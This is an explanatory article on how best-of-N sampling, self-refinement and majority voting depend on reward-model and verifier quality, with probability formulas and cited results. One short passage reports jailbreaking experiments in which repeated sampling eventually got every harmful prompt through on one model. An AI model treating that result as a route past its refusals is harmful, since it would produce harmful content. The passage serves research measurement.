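# Why best-of-N and self-refinement gains depend on reward model quality and long-context instruction following

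## How best-of-N sampling and self-refinement work

Best-of-N sampling and self-refinement are two ways to get a better answer from a language model without retraining it. In best-of-N sampling, the model answers the same prompt N times, and a scoring program picks one answer. In self-refinement, the model answers once, comments on its own answer, and uses those comments to rewrite it. Both use extra computation when the model answers, so researchers classify them as "test-time compute" methods.

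Best-of-N and self-refinement fail for different reasons. Best-of-N only selects among answers the model can already produce, so its gains depend on how well the verifier (anything that scores or accepts answers) chooses. Self-refinement changes the answer itself, so it depends on the model finding what is wrong with a draft and still following every instruction as it rewrites. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between changing the distribution that answers come from and changing how a verifier picks among them. A system can do both by writing a chain of revisions and then having a verifier pick the best version.

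### Sampling and the context window

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. The temperature setting controls how often it draws a token other than the most likely one; at temperature zero it never does. Above zero, two runs on the same prompt soon diverge, because one different token changes the probabilities of every token after it. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines a language model as a map from prompts to distributions over responses, so any one answer is a single draw from a distribution.

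The context window is the largest amount of text, counted in tokens, that the model can take into account at once. It has to hold the prompt and whatever the model has written so far. Windows are now large, but they can still be too small for revision. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five inexpensive models with windows ranging from 131,072 tokens, which is a few hundred pages, to a million. Each answer could use up to 131,072 tokens, including reasoning, and a critique could use as many again. Three of the five models could not fit both, so the revision experiments did not include them.

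### Best-of-N sampling

The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw N answers to the prompt independently.
2. Compute a score for each.
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) made early use of best-of-N sampling, drawing N summaries at temperature 0.7 and keeping the top-scoring one. The method is a simple alternative to further training and leaves the model unchanged. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques.

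Best-of-N sampling works because samples vary in score; if they were all the same, drawing more would not help. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) splits the expected best score into the mean score of one sample plus a bonus that grows with the variance and the number of samples. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 4 samples is on average about 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 about 1.8, and the best of 100 about 2.5. Each further increase takes several times as many samples.

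A small example shows what can go wrong. A property manager asks for a 200-word notice about a water shut-off and sets five requirements: keep it between 190 and 210 words, give the date and hours, give an emergency phone number, ask residents to close their taps, and do not name the contractor. Each of these is a constraint, a single requirement that an answer either meets or breaks. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, write each constraint as a 1 or a 0 and multiply them together, so a draft succeeds only if all of them hold at once. By that measure four out of five is a failure. Suppose the model writes four notices and a reward model, a model whose job is to score answers, rates them:

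| Sample | Words | Constraint broken | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 236 | length | 1.1 |
| B | 204 | none | 1.8 |
| C | 198 | names the contractor | 2.4 |
| D | 201 | no phone number | 0.7 |

Best-of-4 returns C, the clearest and friendliest of the four responses. The manager cannot use it because it names the contractor in a subordinate clause, which the reward model did not penalize. B was usable, and a simple script that counted words and searched for the contractor's name would have rejected C. If the model had sampled only A, C and D, no scorer could have found a usable response. Best-of-N therefore depends both on whether the pool contains a good answer and on whether the scorer picks it. For right-or-wrong tasks, researchers call the chance that the pool contains a correct answer pass@N.

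Yang and colleagues isolated the selection step on programming problems by saving the candidate programs and trying different selection rules on the same pools. Running each candidate on the example inputs published with the problem gave 453 correct submissions out of 500, while having the model read the candidates and name the best gave 376. Most of that gap arose because the judging step often returned no usable choice. Keeping the first available program in those cases would have recovered 61 submissions. The remaining 16 are a smaller but real advantage for choosing by test results over the model's judgement.

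### Reward models and other verifiers

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into one number. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a person's mark on the better one. The standard recipe, which Lambert sets out in detail, assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

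P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each an even chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the model so that the formula gives a high probability to the choices people made, by minimising the negative logarithm of that probability.

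Adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 2.4 means nothing on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons and warns against reading it as an absolute measure. In the example, C scores 0.6 higher than B, which predicts that about 65% of people would prefer C. That prediction could even be accurate, since someone comparing two notices quickly may well overlook the contractor's name too. The reward model only estimates the true reward, which is the answer's real quality, here how useful it is to this manager.

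Other verifiers make different errors. Unit tests run a program on inputs with known outputs and check whether the results match. The program's style doesn't affect the result, but a wrong program can pass if there are too few tests. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules, so the remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't express what its author meant.

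An ordinary language model can act as a judge without special training. It receives the request, two answers and instructions for judging, then writes a verdict. The verdict can address each of the five constraints and explain the judgment, neither of which is possible with a score alone. However, Lambert reports that these judges tend to perform worse than dedicated reward models on benchmarks that test scoring.

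No unit test can check whether a notice sounds courteous, so most everyday writing has to be scored by a reward model or a judge, and both make mistakes. These mistakes matter more as N grows, because each extra sample is another chance to draw an answer that the scorer overrates. Past some point, increasing N can lower the true reward, which is called over-optimisation.

### Self-refinement

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gave self-refinement its name and usual form. A single model writes a draft, comments on it, and rewrites it, using a different prompt for each step and no outside feedback. The commenting prompt includes examples of comments that point to particular phrases and propose concrete changes. The rewriting prompt contains the original request and all earlier drafts and comments, so that the model can avoid repeating its mistakes. The model alternates between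 commenting and rewriting until its comments contain a stop signal or it reaches a fixed limit, which was four rounds in the paper's experiments.

Suppose self-refinement starts with sample D, the notice without a phone number. The model's first comment identifies the missing emergency number. The rewrite adds it, along with a sentence about when to call, which brings the notice to 219 words. The model then trims it to under 210, removing the line that asks residents to close their taps. The next comment confirms that the number is there and marks the notice as ready, so the loop stops with one constraint still broken, as in the first draft. The model could have avoided this by following all five constraints during the rewrite, or caught it by checking all five again in the second comment.

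The whole exchange fits in perhaps a thousand tokens, so the length of the context does not explain this slip. When a model writes a forty-page report under thirty constraints and revises it several times, the request is far from the text the model is working on. Long-context instruction following means obeying every constraint that still applies under those conditions. The distance plausibly makes such slips more common, but this example alone is not evidence of that.

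If the manager writes back that the line about taps is gone, the procedure becomes guided refinement, in which a person or another system identifies the faults and the model only rewrites. Jiang and colleagues tested this on short texts much like the notice, with exact word counts, required phrases and forbidden words. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. Average success across 19 models ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The best recent models almost always repair a short text when they have a complete list of its faults. The experiment deliberately did not test whether they would have found those faults themselves.

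Madaan and colleagues tried their method on seven tasks with three OpenAI models of the day. The figures are percentages, before and after refinement:

| Task | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a review's sentiment | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Dialogue replies | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Making code faster | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
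| Making code readable | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| School mathematics | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |
| Inventing acronyms | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Sentences with 20–30 required words | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |

Self-refinement produces an average gain of around 20 percentage points, but mathematics scores hardly change because ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was that everything looked good in 94% of cases. When an outside source revealed only whether the answer was wrong, the mathematics gains rose to 4.8 points for GPT-3.5, 1.4 for ChatGPT and 0.7 for GPT-4, which had little room to improve. Some of the large gains also call for caution, because GPT-4 judged the results for dialogue, sentiment and acronyms, and it agreed with human judges only 68% to 82% of the time.

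The researchers also examined 35 failures in code and mathematics. In 33% of them, the model's feedback located the error incorrectly, and in 61% it proposed an unsuitable fix. In only 6% was the feedback good but the rewrite wrong. Poor feedback was therefore the main weakness, at least on short problems with few instructions to lose track of.

Some results also suggest that self-refinement depends on how well the model follows instructions in a long context. In one acronym example, the total quality score over four rounds went 11, 17, 12, 17 out of 25, as the third version lost the second's gains in spelling and pronunciation. To fix this, the model scored every version and returned the highest-scoring one, which adds a selection step like the one in best-of-N. Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, often could not follow the rewriting prompt even when given correct feedback, and instead repeated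 its old answer or generated an invented conversation.

To test whether ChatGPT could have done as well by simply writing more answers, human judges compared its refined output with four plain samples and preferred it to all four. This is a harder test than beating only the sample a fallible scorer would have picked. Later work has been less favorable to self-criticism, at least for reasoning. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, finds that nearly all the new systems it covers base their feedback on an outside signal, such as the result of running the code.

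### Majority voting and internal reasoning

Majority voting also draws N answers, but it returns the most common final answer and needs no scorer. This works when answers are short and comparable, like the result of a sum. Four notices about a water shut-off will all be worded differently, and *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) points out that a majority is undefined for free-form text.

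Where voting applies, it can be nearly as accurate as having the model judge the answers, at a lower cost. On identical pools of mathematics answers, Yang and colleagues got 182 of 292 right by voting and 186 by judging, with a fallback when judging failed. Voting cost 12–21% less. Its weakness is that it treats agreement as evidence of correctness. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 hard science questions, and voting hurt on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other, because wrong answers were often the popular ones.

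Internal reasoning also blurs the distinction between sampling and refinement. Current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and a single sample can contain drafts, doubts and second attempts. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) classes this as a third kind of test-time scaling, alongside parallel sampling and sequential revision, because the model itself determines how long the reasoning runs.

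In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often models revise their answers while reasoning. They collected 3,427 reasoning traces from each of eight models on mathematics problems and marked every place where the model reached an answer and then continued. Over 90% of these continuations confirmed the earlier answer, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The text after the first answer took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models date from 2025 or before, and newer ones may make better use of the extra tokens.

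This changes what a single-answer baseline means. The 2023 self-refinement gains were over a model that wrote its reply immediately. When Yang and colleagues measured the benefit of an added round of critique, they compared it with a single attempt that could already use up to 131,072 tokens of reasoning.

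## Whether the samples contain a good answer

Best-of-N fails either because the pool holds no good answer or because the verifier passes over one, as the reward model did with notice B in the water shut-off example. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes the chance of success as a product:

P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(it is selected, given that one exists)

A better reward model can raise only the chance of picking a good answer when the samples contain one. The chance that they contain one depends on the model that generates them and on how many it generates.

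### The chance of drawing a correct answer

Take a single question and let p be the chance that one sample answers it correctly. Each sample fails with probability 1 − p. If the samples are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each sample has a probability p = 0.3 of being correct, the chance that eight independent samples are all wrong is 0.7^8, or about 0.058, so pass@8 is about 94%. Four samples give 76% and sixteen give 99.7%. When p is small, reaching a 95% chance of at least one correct answer takes roughly 3/p samples, which is 300 for p = 0.01 and 3,000 for p = 0.001.

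Only oracle selection, choosing with a perfect verifier, reaches the 94%. Picking one of the eight answers at random gives a correct answer 30% of the time, the same as drawing a single sample.

Researchers don't know in advance the probability p that a single sample is correct, so they draw a larger set of n samples, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random subset of N would include at least one correct sample. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces this estimator to the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, and notes that it assumes the samples for each prompt are drawn independently.

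### From drawing to choosing

Real verifiers fall somewhere between random choice and an oracle, and their chance of success depends on how many correct answers the pool holds. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, therefore split success by that number, k. For each k they multiply the chance of drawing exactly k correct answers by A(k), the chance that the verifier then picks one of them, and add up the results:

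P(success) = Σ (N choose k) p^k (1 − p)^(N−k) A(k), for k from 0 to N

An oracle has A(k) = 1 whenever k is at least 1, and the sum comes to pass@N. Random choice has A(k) = k/N, and the sum comes to p. For something in between, imagine a scorer that is three times as likely to pick any given correct answer as any given wrong one. With p = 0.3 and N = 8:

| Correct answers in the pool | Chance of drawing that many | Chance of picking a correct one |
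|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 0% |
| 1 | 19.8% | 30% |
| 2 | 29.6% | 50% |
| 3 | 25.4% | 64% |
| 4 | 13.6% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 5.8% | 83% or more |

The total success rate is 52%. Of the 48 points of failure, 6 come from pools with no correct answer and 42 from the scorer choosing a wrong answer when a correct one was available. More samples would barely help, because success with this scorer levels off at about 56% as N grows. Yano and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, success at large N is close to the verifier's accuracy on a typical pool, in which a share p of the answers is correct.

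The best-known measurement of the gap is in *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which drew 10,000 answers to each of 128 competition mathematics problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The paper also tested majority voting and reward models for choosing one answer per problem. The accuracy of the method that improved most over that range rose from 40.50% to 41.41%.

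Only the final number was graded, so a correct answer could have been a lucky guess. The researchers checked 105 of Llama's correct solutions to easier school problems by hand and found sound reasoning in over 90%. That is reassuring for Llama, but it doesn't rule out guessing by Pythia-160M, a tiny model whose coverage on the competition problems rose from 0.27% to 57%.

DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250, when the record for a single attempt was 43%. A bug counted as fixed if any attempt passed the benchmark's own tests. A developer without those tests would need another way to find the working patch.

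### Why averages rise more slowly

The formula for pass@N applies to one question at a time. Suppose a benchmark has two questions, one with p = 0.59 and one with p = 0.01, for an average of 0.3. Eight samples almost always solve the first question but solve the second only 8% of the time, so average coverage is 54%, not the 94% the formula gives for p = 0.3. Most of the extra samples on the easy question are wasted. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that putting the average p into the formula always gives an upper bound on coverage.

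The shortfall on real benchmarks is large. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the competition problems 27% of the time on average, which would imply 96% coverage with ten samples. Coverage calculated from each problem's own solve rate is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Newer models show the same pattern on harder tasks. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) tested tasks that require two correct answers in the same run, and GPT-OSS-120B improved from 19.6% with one sample to 38.4% with 128, whereas the single-question formula would predict practically 100%.

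*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) derives how quickly the average miss rate falls as the number of samples, N, grows. On a single question, where each sample is correct with probability p, the chance that all N samples miss falls exponentially with N. Averaged over many questions, it falls only as a power of N, N^−b. Under mild conditions, this happens if and only if the density of questions near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1). If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the average miss rate is 1/(N + 1), so halving it takes about twice as many samples. If there are more very hard questions, say b = 0.5, halving it takes about four times as many.

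An exception supports this explanation. In jailbreaking experiments, where each sample is another attempt to get a model to comply with a harmful request, most models followed a power law, but Llama 3 8B's average success rate rose faster. Every prompt eventually worked on that model, so there was no cluster of nearly impossible cases to slow the average down.

### What correlation between samples means

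Bay and Yearick describe the same spread in difficulty as a correlation. Two attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together, much as members of one household tend to give similar answers in a survey. If ρ is that correlation, N attempts at each question carry as much information about the average score as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. In the two-question benchmark ρ is 0.40, so eight attempts are worth about two. The measured values for two Llama 3 models on two mathematics benchmarks lie between 0.41 and 0.61, which means that even 10,000 attempts per problem are worth only about two for this purpose.

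This result limits how precisely repeated sampling can measure a benchmark score, which can be remedied by adding questions, but it does not limit coverage on any one question. Bay and Yearick also compared five separate runs of a small model on the same problems and found a correlation of about 0.0007 after accounting for difficulty. So the independence assumption behind pass@N holds well for repeated draws from one model, and the apparent correlation between samples comes almost entirely from variation between questions.

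### When the commonest answer is wrong

Majority voting depends on how the wrong answers are distributed as well as on p. Suppose p = 0.3 and the wrong answers are spread over ten alternatives at 7% each. The correct answer is then the most common, so the vote selects it given enough samples. If instead one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, more samples make the vote more likely to select that answer. Coverage with eight samples is 94% in both cases. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) concludes that a log recording only which samples were right is not enough to work out how accurate a vote would have been.

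Voting accuracy on a whole benchmark levels off at the share of questions whose most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick measured this by drawing 256 samples from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for each of 500 competition problems. Coverage reached 88%, while voting accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples. Only 20% of the problems had correct answers in more than half of their samples, so over half of the problems that voting got right were ones where most samples were wrong but disagreed with each other.

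Voting can do harm even with very few samples. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) examined five-sample votes by small Qwen and Gemma models. In the cases where voting did harm, the winning answer had at most two votes 80–90% of the time, and the correct answer was among the samples but lost 42–67% of the time. A good verifier could have picked the correct answer in the cases where it was present, but in the rest none of the samples was correct.

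### Predicting the gain before scoring

Scoring every sample with a reward model can take more compute than generating the samples, so it would be useful to predict whether best-of-N is worth running. Zhang and Li (2027), in *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics*, tried to predict the gains for 56 configurations, each a small model trained in a particular way and applied to mathematics or programming. They sampled 64 answers to each of 200 questions, computed four statistics from the answers, and fitted a linear model that predicts the gain from those statistics, using configurations whose gains they had already measured. The model's ranking of held-out configurations had a correlation of 0.90 with their ranking by actual gain.

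Average answer entropy, which is higher when a model's samples spread over more different answers, predicted almost as well alone as all four statistics did together (0.889 against 0.890 on the same 50 configurations). This makes sense, since a selector has nothing to choose between when all 64 samples give the same answer. Accuracy on a single sample was a poor predictor, with a correlation of −0.24 and a margin of error that easily includes zero. Low accuracy can mean either that the samples contain correct answers for a selector to find or that they contain hardly any.

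The method still requires some initial scoring, typically of about 19 configurations, and computing one of its four statistics requires known correct answers. An earlier version with 18 statistics had a correlation of 0.00 with the gains from majority voting. When Zhang and Li fitted that version without any programming tasks and then applied it to programming, the correlation was −0.56. This may be partly because they counted two programs as agreeing if their function names and arguments matched, even if the programs behaved differently.

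Ranking models is also easier than ranking questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tried to use the model's uncertainty over individual tokens and the agreement between its samples to decide which questions to put to a vote, but neither worked. Samples can agree because they are correct or because they repeat the same mistake.

### Drawing from several models

A second model raises coverage if it succeeds on questions where the first one fails. In the earlier example, the first model has p = 0.59 on one question and p = 0.01 on the other. If a second model has these values reversed, four samples from each model give 97% coverage on both questions, compared with an average of 54% for eight samples from either model alone. If the second model has the same p as the first on each question, there is no gain.

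Iyengar turns this into an exact condition for a perfect verifier. Let p be a model's chance of solving a question in one try. The condition weights each question by the chance that the first model fails it on all N tries, (1 − p)^N, and compares the two models' weighted averages of log(1 − p). Moving some samples to the second model helps only if its average is lower. A model that is worse overall can therefore still be worth adding if it is better on the questions the first leaves unsolved.

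Different models tend to fail on the same questions. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on competition mathematics, the solve rates have a correlation of 0.80, and both models solve 38 of the 128 problems less than 5% of the time. Mixing them would raise the success rate by 5 points if their failures were independent, but the actual gain was 1.6 points. Even after 175 different agent systems attempted a set of 500 software issues, 26 issues remained unsolved.

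The selection step also has to pick out the correct answers that higher coverage adds. *ROBON* (Geuter and Kornhardt, 2025) used four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one reward model on five reasoning benchmarks. With 256 samples, best-of-N on each model alone averaged about 56.3%, and splitting the samples equally among the four models gave 56.0%. The paper's own method reached 58.1%. It chooses one candidate at a time from the four models, using the reward score and agreement with the answers chosen so far. This method had no advantage with 16 samples and did worse than the single models with four samples.

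The improvement is small compared with error margins of about 1.2 points. It may also come as much from better selection as from better coverage, because the agreement term offsets some of the reward model's mistakes. Without rescaling to make reward scores comparable across models, the improvement disappeared.

*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) found that letting a second model overrule the first one's majority vote can improve a weak model, but did not show that this works better than the simpler alternative of using the more accurate model alone.

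### Whether a better reward model always helps

The most that any verifier can add to a single random sample is pass@N − p. For eight samples:

| p | pass@8 | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 0.7 points |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 6.7 points |
| 0.1 | 57.0% | 47.0 points |
| 0.3 | 94.2% | 64.2 points |
| 0.9 | 100.0% | 10.0 points |
| 0.99 | 100.0% | 1.0 point |

The gain peaks at p of about 0.26 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1, so a better reward model doesn't always help. Two verifiers can differ in accuracy only on pools that contain both right and wrong answers, so *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares its selectors only on those pools. Brown and colleagues sampled 10,000 programs per problem from each of the Pythia models on a set of competitive programming tasks, and none was correct, so even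 a perfect verifier would have scored zero.

Two experiments got different results from better verification on hard problems, probably because "hard" meant different things. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) found that a better way of generating test inputs added little on easy problems and most on the hardest group. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that strong verifiers had little advantage over weak ones on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and when a strong model had written the answers. The second study measured difficulty by how often the model being tested succeeded, so its hardest problems are ones that model almost never solves. A benchmark's hard group can still include many problems that the model sometimes solves.

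Long lists of instructions push p, the probability that a single sample is good, towards zero. If an answer has to meet five constraints and the model meets each one 80% of the time, independently of the others, p is 0.33 and eight samples will usually include a good answer. With thirty such constraints, p is about 0.001 and eight samples include a good answer only about 1% of the time. Real constraints aren't independent, so these numbers are only a guide, but best-of-N can fail on a detailed brief even with a flawless reward model.

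Drawing far more samples can make up for a small p, but it also adds many wrong answers to the pool. With p = 0.001, 3,000 samples give 95% coverage, and the pool then holds about three correct answers and nearly 3,000 wrong ones. A verifier that accepted 1% of the wrong answers would accept about thirty of them.

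## How false acceptances cap accuracy

If the verifier in the last example also accepts the three correct answers, an answer picked at random from the accepted ones is correct about 9% of the time. Drawing more samples doesn't change this rate, because it adds right and wrong answers to the accepted set in the same proportion. With 30,000 samples, the verifier would accept about 30 right answers and 300 wrong ones.

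### The accuracy of an accepted answer

Two rates describe a verifier that accepts or rejects answers to a question. The true positive rate, T, is the share of right answers it accepts. The false positive rate, F, is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If one sample is correct with probability p, the chance that it is right and accepted is Tp, and the chance that it is wrong and accepted is F(1 − p). Bayes' rule then gives the accuracy of an accepted answer:

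P(correct, given accepted) = Tp / (Tp + F(1 − p))

With p = 0.3, T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, 27% of samples are correct and accepted, and 7% are wrong and accepted, so 79% of accepted answers are correct.

The number of samples does not appear in this formula. It affects only the chance that the verifier accepts anything at all. Iyengar derives the success rate of a system that draws N answers and returns a random one of those the verifier accepts:

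P(success) = Tp / (Tp + F(1 − p)) × [1 − (1 − Tp − F(1 − p))^N]

In the example, success rises from 64% with four samples to 77% with eight and 79% with sixteen, then stays there, although pass@16 is 99.7%. False acceptances lower success only slightly when N is small. Iyengar proves that they lower the success rate by at most N × F, so with a verifier whose F is 0.1%, the loss over ten samples is at most one percentage point.

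By Bayes' rule, the odds that an accepted answer is right are T/F times the odds that a random sample is right. For accepted answers to be 95% accurate, T/F has to be about 2 when p = 0.9, 44 when p = 0.3 and nearly 1,900 when p = 0.01. Questions with the lowest p, which need the most samples, therefore also need the most selective verifier.

False acceptances reduce accuracy, while false rejections mostly increase the number of samples needed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that a language model acting as verifier on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. It also lists a different test, in which the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. For a question with p = 0.3, those rates imply accuracy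 ceilings of 52% for the language model and 93% for the reward model. The comparison somewhat favors the reward model, because its test used artificially corrupted answers, which may be easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes.

A strict verifier can still lower accuracy when there are few samples. Iyengar studied a coding agent whose patches were scored by a language model. When the agent had one attempt per issue, discarding patches that scored below 0.5 cut the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the agent had no other patch to submit.

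Taking a majority verdict from several judges raises the accuracy ceiling only if it raises the ratio of T, the share of correct answers accepted, to F, the share of wrong answers accepted. Iyengar tested this with eight language-model judges. On MATH-500, going from one judge call to nine raised T from 93.1% to 95.5% and F from 50.7% to 53.4%, so the ratio fell slightly. The judges often made the same mistakes, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut F by a quarter and improved success by 4.8 points with 64 samples.

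### The ROC curve and best-of-N

A threshold turns a reward model's score into a decision to accept or reject an answer. Lowering the threshold raises both T, the share of right answers accepted, and F, the share of wrong answers accepted. The ROC curve plots T against F as the threshold falls, from (0, 0), where the reward model accepts nothing, to (1, 1), where it accepts everything. If the scores are unrelated to correctness, the curve is a diagonal line. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one, which is 0.5 when scores are unrelated to correctness and 1 for a perfect reward model.

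Best-of-N has no threshold, but Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that its accuracy on a single question depends only on p and the ROC curve. The case of two samples is easy to work out. Both are right with probability p². One is right and the other wrong with probability 2p(1 − p), and the scorer then picks the right one with probability AUC. So the accuracy of best-of-2 is

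p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUC

With p = 0.3 and an AUC of 0.8, this is 0.09 + 0.42 × 0.8, or 42.6%. A perfect scorer would reach 51%.

For larger N, consider how a wrong answer can win. Any of the N samples could be the winner, and it is wrong with probability 1 − p. Let F be the share of wrong answers that would outscore it. Each of the other N − 1 samples has to score lower, which happens with probability

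ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))

Since F is a rank among wrong answers, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Averaging over those values gives the chance that a wrong answer wins, and the accuracy of best-of-N is the remainder:

1 − N(1 − p) ∫ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF, for F from 0 to 1

For a perfect scorer T(F) is always 1, and the formula comes to pass@N.

As N grows, ψ(F)^(N−1) shrinks to almost nothing except where F is close to 0, so only the very highest scores matter. If the curve leaves the origin with slope s, right answers reach those scores s times as often as wrong ones. Putting T/F = s into Bayes' rule gives the limit:

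sp / (sp + 1 − p)

For p = 0.3 the limit is about 46% when s = 2, 81% when s = 10 and 96% when s = 50.

The limit is 1 if the curve starts above the origin (T(0) > 0). Some share of the right answers then outscores every wrong answer, and with enough samples one of them appears. If 5% of right answers outscore every wrong answer and p = 0.3, then 200 samples include at least one of them 95% of the time. A proof checker is an example, because it accepts no invalid proof.

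The same scorer's highest scores can be more reliable in some subjects than in others. Iyengar tested Weaver, which combines the scores of many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for picking among answers that a judge accepted. On GPQA, the highest-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, below the 46–49% from a single judge call.

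### Why small N does not predict large N

Two scorers can have the same AUC but very different limits on accuracy. Suppose p = 0.3. A lenient scorer gives the same high mark to every right answer and to 40% of the wrong ones, and the same low mark to the rest. A strict scorer gives its top mark to 60% of right answers and to no wrong ones, and gives all other answers random lower marks. Both have an AUC of 0.8.

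| Samples | Lenient scorer | Strict scorer | Perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 42.6% | 51.0% |
| 4 | 50.1% | 61.4% | 76.0% |
| 8 | 51.7% | 82.6% | 94.2% |
| 16 | 51.7% | 96.4% | 99.7% |

The first two scorers have indistinguishable accuracy with one or two samples. By four samples, accuracy with the lenient scorer is close to its limit, while accuracy with the strict one keeps rising to 100%.

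Dorner and colleagues prove a much stronger version of this. For any scorer whose limit is below 1, and any number n, there are other scorers that match its measured accuracy at every N up to n as closely as one likes, some with a limit of 0 and others with a limit of 1.

The proof changes only the extreme top of the ranking. If a share δ of the wrong answers outscores every right answer, the accuracy of best-of-N drops by at most (1 − p)Nδ, where p is the probability that a sample is right. With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.0001, the loss is at most 0.7 points at 100 samples, but accuracy approaches zero as N grows. Measuring the top 0.01% of wrong answers takes many thousands of samples.

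If the curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right, more samples never lower accuracy. Even then, small-N results can't rule out that accuracy approaches 1 as N grows.

Ordinary curves are often less dramatic than these worst cases. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) examined 185 sets of scored answers in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* and found that the median best-of-N curve came within about 3 points of its best value by ten samples. Proving that a particular curve has levelled off takes more answers, because a rare answer that outscores everything else can decide the result at large N. Ruling one out to within 3 points, for budgets of up to 64 samples, takes on the order of 2,000 answers.

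Measuring the verifier's error rates sometimes improves accuracy forecasts. Iyengar used 32 samples per problem to predict accuracy at up to 8,192. With a simulated verifier, extending the curve with a power law missed by 7.6 points on average, while a forecast based on the verifier's measured error rates missed by 1.9. With real tests on programming problems, the power law missed by 2.8 points and the error-rate forecast by 2.1. The power law did better for picking the highest-scoring patch on software issues, although that test went only as far as 16 attempts. Extrapolation is often roughly right, but the curve alone doesn't show when it will be badly wrong.

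### Sampling until the verifier accepts

Instead of fixing N, a system can draw answers one at a time and return the first that the verifier accepts, a method called rejection sampling. Its accuracy is the one from Bayes' rule, and the average number of samples it needs is

1 / (Tp + F(1 − p))

If each sample has a probability p = 0.3 of being correct and the verifier is perfect, sampling until the verifier accepts an answer takes 3.3 samples on average and always gives a correct answer. Best-of-4 uses four samples and is right only 76% of the time.

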